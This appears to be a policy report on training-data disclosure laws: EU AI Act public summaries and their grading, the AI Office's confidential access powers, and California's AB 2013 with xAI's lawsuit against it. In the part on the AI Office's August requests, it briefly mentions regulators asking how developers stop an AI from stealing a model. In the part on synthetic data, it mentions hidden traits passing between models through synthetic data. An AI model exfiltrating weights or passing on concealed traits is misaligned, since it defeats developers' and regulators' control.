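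The grading treats optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can obey the law and still lose marks. Providers don't lose marks for parts of the template that don't apply to them, which helps developers with simple data. The graders read the documents but didn't see the training data, so false statements could score highly if they were well written.

By 12 January 2026 the researchers had found five summaries. The best was for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, and scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The summaries from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI also scored fairly well. The fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness, and Microsoft had not labelled it as a public summary. Microsoft had answered a question about training data by saying that it "follows all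 relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported average grades of about C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The figure of 46 is preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if Sol is a version of Luna.

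| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Several omissions recurred in August. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which edition. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires this. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a technique to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI did not mention child abuse images in its section on illegal content. This omission is striking given the findings on LAION-5B, and more so because xAI's Grok models can generate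 images.

Many of the documents were also hard to find. The lab found some only after following several links, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

### Trade secrets, or weak enforcement and fear of suits?

The Commission says openly that trade secrecy shaped the template. Trade secrecy may not explain the missing and vague answers, however, because the Commission had already removed the details it considered sensitive. A provider that leaves a required field blank is keeping more secret than the regulator allowed.

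The timing points to weak enforcement. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had all come out after the duty took effect, each with no more than a paragraph or so about its training data. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July 2026, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July. The data had not become less valuable to rivals that week, but fines were to become possible on 2 August.

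There are more charitable explanations for the missing summaries. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required, and some delay was understandable with nine days' notice. But small teams with far fewer lawyers had published summaries by then. Maynard suggests in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that most of the developers without summaries were relying on the later deadline for older models. That can't explain the missing summaries for Mistral's 3-series or Claude Fable 5, which Maynard lists as Anthropic's current flagship, because both came out after the cut-off.

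The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says officials wrote to developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The number of summaries then roughly doubled. In early August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

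Enforcement seems to have had much less effect on the quality of the summaries. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated a month after fines became possible, got the same grades as its July summary for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 also got the same grades as the one for Fable 5. Perhaps the AI Office had not yet addressed vague answers, or perhaps the developers have a reason to be vague that outweighs the prospect of a fine.

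The missing details suggest that developers may be more concerned about lawsuits than about competitors. A rival would learn very little from knowing which edition of Common Crawl a developer used, but a newspaper could use that information to check whether its articles were in the archive at the time. A list of crawled domains would also help a plaintiff decide whom to sue. The lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and notes that Anthropic's summaries contained nothing about the domains it had scraped.

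Anthropic is more forthcoming about its conduct. Its *model training notice* says that its crawler respects websites' requests not to be crawled and does not bypass passwords, which would help Anthropic in court. A company worried mainly about rivals would have no particular reason to publish the helpful facts and omit the awkward ones, though a company might also do this just to look good.

Domain lists have some competitive value. In 2021 Google DeepMind published the top 20 domains in its MassiveWeb dataset, which together supplied 15% of the data, and Hugging Face says they give a good sense of what kinds of text the company favoured. A rival might learn something similar from a list today. Open Future doubts that a rival would learn much, because all the large developers seem to train on almost everything publicly available, so their lists would look nearly identical. Nobody can test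 this until at least two of them publish their lists.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz attribute the secrecy to both competition and liability. They write that developers disclosed more until the race to build better models created both reasons for secrecy. Because the two reasons arose at about the same time, the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

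### Do the high scorers have less to lose?

The best grades went mostly to developers that had little to hide. Pleias, a small French company, is known for training on text that is free of copyright or openly licensed. Maynard notes that the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 all report using no user data or commercially licensed data and doing no crawling of their own, and that openness is central to how they present themselves. Publishing a summary has almost no downside for them and helps their reputation. Their success shows that filling in the form is not too much work for small developers, which was a reasonable worry, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI would lose by publishing a summary.

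These developers also lack both motives for secrecy, because they have told rivals most of what they know and run less risk of a copyright suit. A company with commercial secrets but little legal exposure would be a better test. Bria AI comes close, because it sells image models and says that it trains only on licensed data. Its grades are B+ and A+. But the template requires so little about licensed data that Bria could earn those grades without disclosing its suppliers or its data mixture.

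No summary on the tracker clearly fits the reverse case, a company with no commercial secrets but serious legal exposure. On the evidence so far, fear of lawsuits explains the particular omissions better than trade secrecy does, and the lack of penalties explains how developers got away with them for a year. Carelessness may explain some of the rest. For example, Mistral gains nothing obvious from leaving out the names of its crawlers, since a crawler normally sends its name to each website it visits.

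### What a safety auditor learns from one summary

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is a fair example of what a leading developer publishes. Together with Maynard's reading of it, it answers a few questions that matter for safety:

- **Did OpenAI build the model by modifying an earlier one?** OpenAI says not, so the auditor does not have to look for an older model's training data first.
- **Were there images, audio or video in the data?** Yes, so a search for abuse images would make sense.
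- **Did OpenAI train on data from its users?** Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. This raises privacy questions, and it also gives users a possible way to plant text.
- **How much text did the model train on?** More than 10 trillion tokens. The Commission has no higher range, and SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a laptop, is in the same one.

All of this is OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

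Even if OpenAI had filled in every field perfectly, most of an auditor's other questions would remain unanswered. The section on illegal content requires a description of the filters, which does not show whether known abuse images got past them. Leaked test questions would almost never appear, because a set of a few thousand questions is far below the 3% limit. An auditor worried about planted text could learn whether OpenAI had crawled a suspect website only if the site was in the top 10%, and a site outside the top 10% could easily hold the planted documents.

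A complete summary could help auditors most with synthetic data. Hidden traits can pass from one model to another through such data, so an auditor would want to know which model generated it. The template requires developers to name the model if it is on the market. They need to give only some general information about their own unreleased models, which a leading developer may well use to generate much of its synthetic data. The lab found the August summaries ambiguous on synthetic data too.

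A summary can also cover several releases. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its descriptions of the types and quantities of data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Providers must update a summary when further training makes it materially out of date, but an auditor is unlikely to learn from such a broad document why version 6.2 behaves differently from version 6.

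The blueprint would have helped with some of this, particularly the filters, but it would not have let anyone search the data for abuse images, leaked tests or planted text.

### The decisions behind the list

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would leave out the most important facts: why someone included them, what they considered and rejected, and how anyone could object. For example, developers do not disclose how their web crawlers discover new pages or choose which to fetch first, and research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language websites run by institutions. Orr adds that developers write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy story that leaves out the improvisation.

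*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reaches a similar view from research on mandatory disclosure, including studies of nutrition labels. It distinguishes between problems in specifying what companies must disclose, problems in enforcing the rule, and doubts about whether disclosure changes anything. The EU's summaries have trouble in all three areas. The domain rule is ambiguous, the penalties came a year late, and it is unclear what a reader can do with "more than 10 trillion tokens".

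Orr is right that a list reveals little about a developer's intentions, which matter in a safety audit. For example, engineers might notice that a filter is letting through instructions for making nerve agents, but keep the filter because a stricter one lowered the model's chemistry scores. An auditor could not learn this from the finished dataset, but might learn it from an email or a record of the experiments.

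However, companies can easily supply reasons that are hard to verify, whereas an auditor can check a list against the data. Orr's proposal therefore works best alongside a list. It also needs records from the time of the decision, because an explanation written for publication would have the same tidiness that Orr criticizes.

Publishing those records would also be much harder to reconcile with protecting trade secrets than publishing a list of websites. A record of which filters a developer tried, and which improved the model, is close to the most valuable thing a rival could read. A confidentiality agreement would largely address that concern, but it would do little to reassure a developer whose records also discuss whether to download a pirated library.

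## What the EU regulator can demand in confidence

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand records in confidence from providers of general-purpose AI models. Officials can ask for far more than the public summaries contain, and the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But these powers do not explicitly cover the models' training datasets, so it is uncertain whether officials could insist on reading them.

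### A fuller description, for officials only

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to write technical documentation about their models. As the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions, they must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the provider must describe:

- the type of data and where it came from;
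- how the provider obtained and selected it;
- how the provider cleaned and filtered it;
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- any measures for detecting unsuitable sources and biases.

The provider must also explain why it made its key design choices in training. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must supply further documentation, including a description of any fine-tuning.

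This documentation fills some of the largest gaps in the public summaries. An official could learn what criteria besides legality a developer used to select its data, and so perhaps whether it removed papers on enhancing viruses. However, the required detail varies with the "size and risk profile of the model". The documentation also only describes the data, so nobody can use it to search the data for planted text.

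### Could officials ask for the data itself?

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows officials who find the documentation insufficient to request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".

The power to request information under Article 91 arguably covers datasets, since a dataset is information in the ordinary sense of the word and the article lists no exceptions. But the Act explicitly names datasets in its rules for high-risk systems, so a court might conclude that legislators left them out of Article 91 on purpose. No court seems to have ruled on this.

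The request also has to relate to one of the provider's duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce dangers such as help with making biological weapons. If a provider relies on filtering training data to reduce such a danger, officials could plausibly argue that they need to check whether the filter worked. Other providers' duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and the public summary, so a safety request to one of them would have a weaker basis.

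Officials may not need the dataset, because they could send a provider the fingerprints of known abuse images, or the questions from a published test, and ask how many appeared in the training data. That is clearly a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, whether on purpose or through negligence, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. Officials would still be relying on the provider's own search, and they could fine the provider for a false answer only if they found out it was false.

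### Access to the model

The AI Office can also evaluate a model directly, either because the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through a software interface or other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies that evaluators may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the evaluation.

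Datasets are not on this list, but the list is open-ended. Providers must give access to all "elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, and the Commission could argue that training data is one of them. Annex XI gives this argument a little support, since it includes information on training data among the "elements" that a provider must describe. The counterargument is that Article 92 concerns access to a model, and a model can run without its training data. The reference to employees doesn't settle the matter either, because although some employees can read the training data, the regulation is about their access to the model.

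Evaluators have little need for the training data to answer some questions. For example, if they have the model's weights, they can test for dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it. But the weights are a poor substitute for the data when evaluators need to check it for abuse images or leaked test questions.

### What confidentiality protects, and what it leaves exposed

Everyone who helps apply the Act must protect the trade secrets and other intellectual property they encounter. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" and requires them to store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

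These duties bind the recipient. A provider could argue that a request goes beyond what is "necessary", but Article 78 does not let it refuse a proper request because the answer contains a trade secret. For a developer worried about rivals, this is close to the best form of confidential access.

Article 78 gives less protection to a developer worried about liability. It does not override any duty to provide information under the criminal law of EU countries, so a developer could not count on officials to keep quiet about abuse images in its training data. It also lets authorities share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The Commission's rules on fines do not give copyright plaintiffs access to its case file, which is open only to the company under investigation and that company's advisers. But a plaintiff could still ask a court to make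 the developer hand over its own copy of what it sent to the Commission.

### Full access to the data behind high-risk systems

The Act is much more direct about high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Under *Article 74*, the national authorities that police these products get "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets where relevant and necessary for their work. The European Commission's *Annex 7* gives similar access to notified bodies, the organisations that governments approve to certify products before sale. They can inspect the data remotely where appropriate.

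Many notified bodies are private companies. EU legislators evidently thought that a private assessor could read a company's entire training set without destroying its trade secrets. This makes it hard to argue that intellectual property law rules out the same access to a general-purpose model's training data.

The amount of training data may explain the difference. A hiring tool can learn to discriminate from a fairly small set of past decisions, which an assessor can examine in full. Nobody can read trillions of words, but assessors could still search them by computer.

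Authorities will have to wait to use this access. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July. Gao's article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Gao adds that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision.

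It is also unclear what "full access" covers when a hiring tool is built on someone else's general-purpose model. The Act's original wording, in compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 75*, suggests that full access doesn't include the data used to train that model. A national authority that cannot get information about the model must ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

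### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 in letters titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

Besides the questions about copyright, officials wrote to some developers of the most advanced models about security, as Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv. They asked how the developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor the way a model is used after release. The requests followed several widely reported security incidents at AI companies.

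Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Some leading developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them. The European Commission describes such informal talks as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

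As far as is publicly known, the first formal questions about training data concerned copyright rather than safety. A demand to see how a developer had filtered biology papers would have tested the limits of Article 91, but there is no public sign of one. The office that asks about copyright might also ask about dangerous data, so a developer with legal exposure has a reason to be guarded with it on both subjects, which complicates future safety audits.

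Nothing about the replies seems to be public. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stressed that the Commission had asked for information and had not published any findings. There had apparently been no fine or formal evaluation by early December. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request gets a second one before it risks a fine for not answering. The lack of news may mean that the companies are cooperating.

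### Who decides what counts as a trade secret?

In the public summaries, providers largely decide for themselves what to keep secret. The European Court of Justice rejected a similar practice in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An individual known as CK had used EU data protection law to ask a credit scoring company how it processed CK's personal data. The company refused to explain fully, citing trade secrets.

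The court held that a company in this position must at least show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the individual may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

Margoni and King (2026) argue in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* for applying this approach to training data. They point to a similar judgment about public contracts, *Antea Polska* (2022), in which the court held that public bodies cannot simply accept a bidder's word that part of its bid is secret. Public bodies have to ask for evidence, assess it, and disclose the essential content in neutral terms where possible.

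Margoni and King derive three rules for the public summaries:

1. A provider cannot leave out required information just by citing Article 78. It must show that the information meets the legal definition of a trade secret and that secrecy is necessary.
2. The AI Office or a national authority checks each claim and gives reasons for its decision, which the provider can challenge in court.
3. Even if the claim succeeds, the provider must publish something intelligible, such as the categories of data, the sources and the period they cover.

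Under the proposal, providers would also file the exact composition of their private datasets with the authorities, along with a declaration for each claimed secret. Authorities or vetted outsiders could inspect the sensitive material on secure computers. A public register of anonymised decisions would discourage companies from claiming too much secrecy.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency rules for AI systems by treating basic facts about how a system works as proprietary. The proposal would deal well with such excessive claims, because a provider that had to justify each secret separately would struggle to explain why the edition of Common Crawl it used should be secret.

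However, Margoni and King may underestimate how much training data counts as a trade secret. They doubt that large web datasets usually qualify, because the contents are public and too diffuse, and they think the instructions for selecting the data are more likely to. But the legal definition also covers the precise way public parts are assembled, so a carefully filtered web crawl could well qualify.

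### Does the credit scoring case carry over?

CK had a personal right of access, which the court protected against a company's refusal. The AI Act gives the public no right to inspect training data, and the closest equivalent is the public summary. Margoni and King acknowledge that the case comes from a different field, but they argue that both kinds of transparency exist so that people can use other rights. Their argument is plausible for a novelist who suspects that a developer copied her books, but much less so for a safety auditor, who usually has no right of their own to enforce.

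In practice, providers do not need to claim secrecy over most of what an auditor lacks, because the Commission's template does not require them to disclose it. Reviewing secrecy claims will not reveal a filter's thresholds if no rule requires the provider to disclose them. The confidential filings that Margoni and King propose would help, but the credit scoring judgment does not require them. Requiring them would take new legislation, or at least an ambitious use of Article 91.

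The Commission has already adopted a version of the procedure for a narrower purpose. Its July regulation lets it require companies to justify their secrecy claims document by document when it is preparing to fine a provider. If a company does not justify a claim, the Commission may treat that claim as invalid. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an "overriding interest" in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object.

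These rules determine what the accused provider and its lawyers may read to defend themselves, but they don't give independent auditors any access. They do suggest that officials consider it feasible to check trade secret claims one at a time, the part of Margoni and King's proposal that a sceptic might otherwise call unworkable.

### Staff, leaks and conflicts of interest

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit overseeing models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports, however, that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts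 has held its first meeting and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become lead scientific adviser. The office has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety.

A staff shortage would affect data audits more than most other audits. Searching a training set takes engineers and a lot of computing power, and someone who has never built a filter will learn little from its settings. Many of the people with this experience work for the developers.

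The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, from the panel or through an open call. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but groups that have tested frontier models will often have had them, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

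Developers reasonably worry about leaks, since a regulator that held the data pipelines of several companies would be an attractive target for hackers. The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. In a case about a fine, outside advisers who have read the file must report any move to the accused company or a competitor within three years. The regulation does not require this of the experts who evaluate models, although they too have a duty of secrecy.

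As with private auditors, the best answer is probably to let officials search the data on the developer's own computers. Nothing in Articles 91 or 92 seems to prevent this.

### Auditors whom the Commission has not appointed

All these powers belong to public authorities. An independent auditor can apply to become one of the Commission's experts or try to interest the authorities. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). None of these routes entitles an outsider to see a document. Auditors the Commission appoints must keep what they learn secret, so the public may never hear their findings.

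Other auditors depend on what developers agree to show them. The main agreement is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote at the Commission's request. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent developer that has not signed.

In the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Signatories also agree to give evaluation teams adequate information, which can include relevant training data where the risk and the type of test require it.

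That is more explicit about training data than Article 91 or 92, but easier to avoid, because the developer normally chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge which data is relevant. An evaluator who disagrees has no obvious way to appeal.

Signatories have a reason to keep their promises. Christoph notes that the Commission has offered them more trust, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests and more detailed ones. In August, officials asked how much access outside evaluators get, possibly to check whether developers deserve that trust. Evaluators would gain some indirect leverage if the AI Office treated an unjustified refusal to show relevant data as a failure to follow the code, but there is no public sign yet that it does.

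## California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge to it

California requires AI developers to publish a description of their training data, but it doesn't give any official confidential access to further details. xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, is an unusual test of a trade secrecy claim, because developers rarely have to defend one before a judge.

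### Twelve topics and no penalty of its own

The law is AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
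2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. how many data points they contain, for which a range will do;
4. what types of data points they contain;
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
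9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
11. when the developer first used the data;
12. whether the system used synthetic data in its development.

The duty covers systems released to Californians since 1 January 2022, including free ones, and extends to companies that substantially modify an existing system. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It does not exempt small companies or open-weight models. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it does not exempt trade secrets either.

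The ninth topic, data cleaning and its purpose, matters most for a safety audit. The EU template covers how providers remove illegal content, but California requires developers to disclose any cleaning, so a developer that removed papers on enhancing viruses arguably has to say so. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that without transparency, nobody can tell whether a developer has removed that data.

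The statute doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A developer could still answer with a phrase like "we filter harmful content". This vagueness is partly the result of lobbying. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues at Stanford, traces how the bill changed after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give general ranges for the number of data points.

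AB 2013 also sets no penalties. The state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far below the EU's maximum fines. It is unclear how a California court would count violations. The state seems to intend some enforcement, because its Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. A novelist whose book a developer copied would have to show that the missing disclosure, not just the copying, cost her money. Even then, she could get only an injunction or restitution.

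### What the companies posted

| Company | What it published | What a safety auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A short document covering its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with collection starting around 2018 | User data and synthetic data went in, but not into which model or in what form |
| Google | One brief statement for services from Search and YouTube to Gemini, admitting that datasets may include copyrighted and personal material | Almost nothing about any particular model |
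| Anthropic | The most detailed of the three that Shen and colleagues compared. It tries to address every topic and gives some details of how the company acquires and processes data | Some idea of what to ask about filtering |
| xAI | Broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties | Little beyond what an auditor would have guessed |

None of these answers would let an auditor check for abuse images, leaked tests or planted text. Dates could in principle help with leaked tests, because a developer can't have trained on an exam that appeared after it stopped collecting data. But OpenAI's collection period starts in 2018 and covers all of its systems, so it rules out very little.

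xAI posted its summary while suing to avoid having to. Perhaps the law demands nothing secret, in which case the company has little to complain about. Or perhaps xAI wrote less than the law requires and hopes to win before anyone objects. The state has apparently not tested the second possibility in court.

### Why better summaries may not be enough

Shen and colleagues identify three mistakes that legislators make about data transparency, and they use AB 2013 as their main example.

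A "specification gap" is a mismatch between a law's goals and the information it requires. AB 2013, for example, aims to protect people's personal data, but it only requires developers to state whether their datasets contain any. To find out whether a model was trained on her records, a person would need "membership access", a way to submit a document and be told whether it was in the training data. No current policy requires developers to provide this.

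The same mismatch affects safety audits. A description is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a developer has a procedure for removing test questions, but an auditor who wants to know whether a particular question remained in the training data needs membership access. An auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents the people who will use the model.

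The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Campaigners often describe training data summaries as nutrition labels for AI, so Shen and colleagues examined how real nutrition labels have worked in practice. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

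AB 2013 is harder to enforce than food-labeling rules. It names no agency to enforce it, prescribes no format, and requires disclosures too general to verify from the model alone. A laboratory can check a food label by testing the food, but no equivalent test can verify the claim that a model was trained on "publicly available data".

The risk of liability also gives developers a reason to write as little as possible in their summaries, because the damages in a copyright suit could far exceed the penalties for a bad one. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply.

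Finally, the impact gap is the assumption that disclosure changes what companies do. Consumers can't easily punish a developer for training on copyrighted books if all its competitors did the same. Companies can also respond in ways that defeat the law's purpose. After US law began requiring labels for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out.

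The impact gap matters less to auditors, who don't need to switch chatbots to use a disclosure. Shen and colleagues recommend writing rules for intermediaries who can interpret technical information, and a safety auditor is a good example. Much of their evidence on enforcement and impact comes from other industries, and they finished the paper just after AB 2013 came into force. But the summaries companies have posted so far give little reason to think the paper was too pessimistic.

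### When does forced disclosure become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI's complaint calls training datasets and their usage trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that if California forces the company to publish them, the state destroys its property and should have to pay for it.

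Hattingh distinguishes two versions of this argument. In the more aggressive one, the law is a "per se" taking, as if the state had seized xAI's land to build a road. He knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret. The comparison is awkward because California would not acquire the secret for itself, and because xAI would have to show that the summary reveals the secret and doesn't just offer clues to it.

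The more conventional version is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, a rule that interferes with property so severely that it amounts to taking it. Courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 Supreme Court case: the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had invested with the reasonable expectation that the government would not act this way.

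The ruling in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case, depended on those expectations, which Monsanto could claim only while a statute guaranteed confidentiality. xAI's position looks more like Monsanto's in the periods without a guarantee. California never promised to keep training data summaries confidential, and everything xAI has built since September 2024 came after the law passed. The company replies that it learned of the rules only a year after it started work, and that American law has long protected trade secrets. Hattingh answers that states have required disclosures for just as long, including disclosure of the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. He thinks a company entering a new, barely regulated industry should have expected regulation to come.

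Two differences from Monsanto's case help xAI. First, Monsanto gave its data to a regulator in return for permission to sell pesticides, while xAI had kept its methods to itself. Second, AB 2013 applies to systems released as far back as 2022. A company can avoid a condition on future sales by leaving California, but it can't undo a past release. A court could therefore find the law fair for new models but question whether it is fair for old ones.

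But xAI's challenge depends on whether the summary contains a trade secret at all. If xAI has invented a rule for choosing web pages that makes its models better at mathematics, it can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule. It may also have found an ideal way to divide data between pretraining and later stages, but AB 2013 doesn't require it to disclose the division. Hattingh considers it very unlikely that a document as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's would disclose a trade secret.

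### The district court asks which secrets

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

xAI had argued that rivals could copy its strategy if they learned its sources, the size of its datasets and how it cleaned them. As Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports, the judge agreed that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own was distinctive. For instance, it might have pointed to a source that competitors overlook or an unusual method of cleaning. Instead the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry",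 in words from the order that appear in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

xAI could not safely describe a secret in a public filing, but US courts routinely let companies file trade secrets under seal. If a developer has a particular secret that a summary would expose, it can show the secret to a judge, who is not a competitor.

The ruling leaves open whether the law is constitutional. Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but to block a law at this stage, a company has to show that it will probably win.

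### Is a training data summary commercial speech?

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel particular speech | A compelling interest, and a rule that fits it tightly |
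| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Limits on commercial speech, and compelled commercial speech that fails the conditions for *Zauderer* | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without going much further than it needs to |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Compelled commercial speech that is factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

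xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that California would probably win. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that AB 2013 gives the public information for deciding whether to use xAI's model or another one. He relied on a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, about an Oregon law on drug prices.

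xAI argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, and that it has no commercial wish to publish a summary. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, replies that the second argument would undermine most labels. Cigarette makers don't want to print health warnings either. The nonprofit wants the court to go further than Bernal did and apply the lenient *Zauderer* test.

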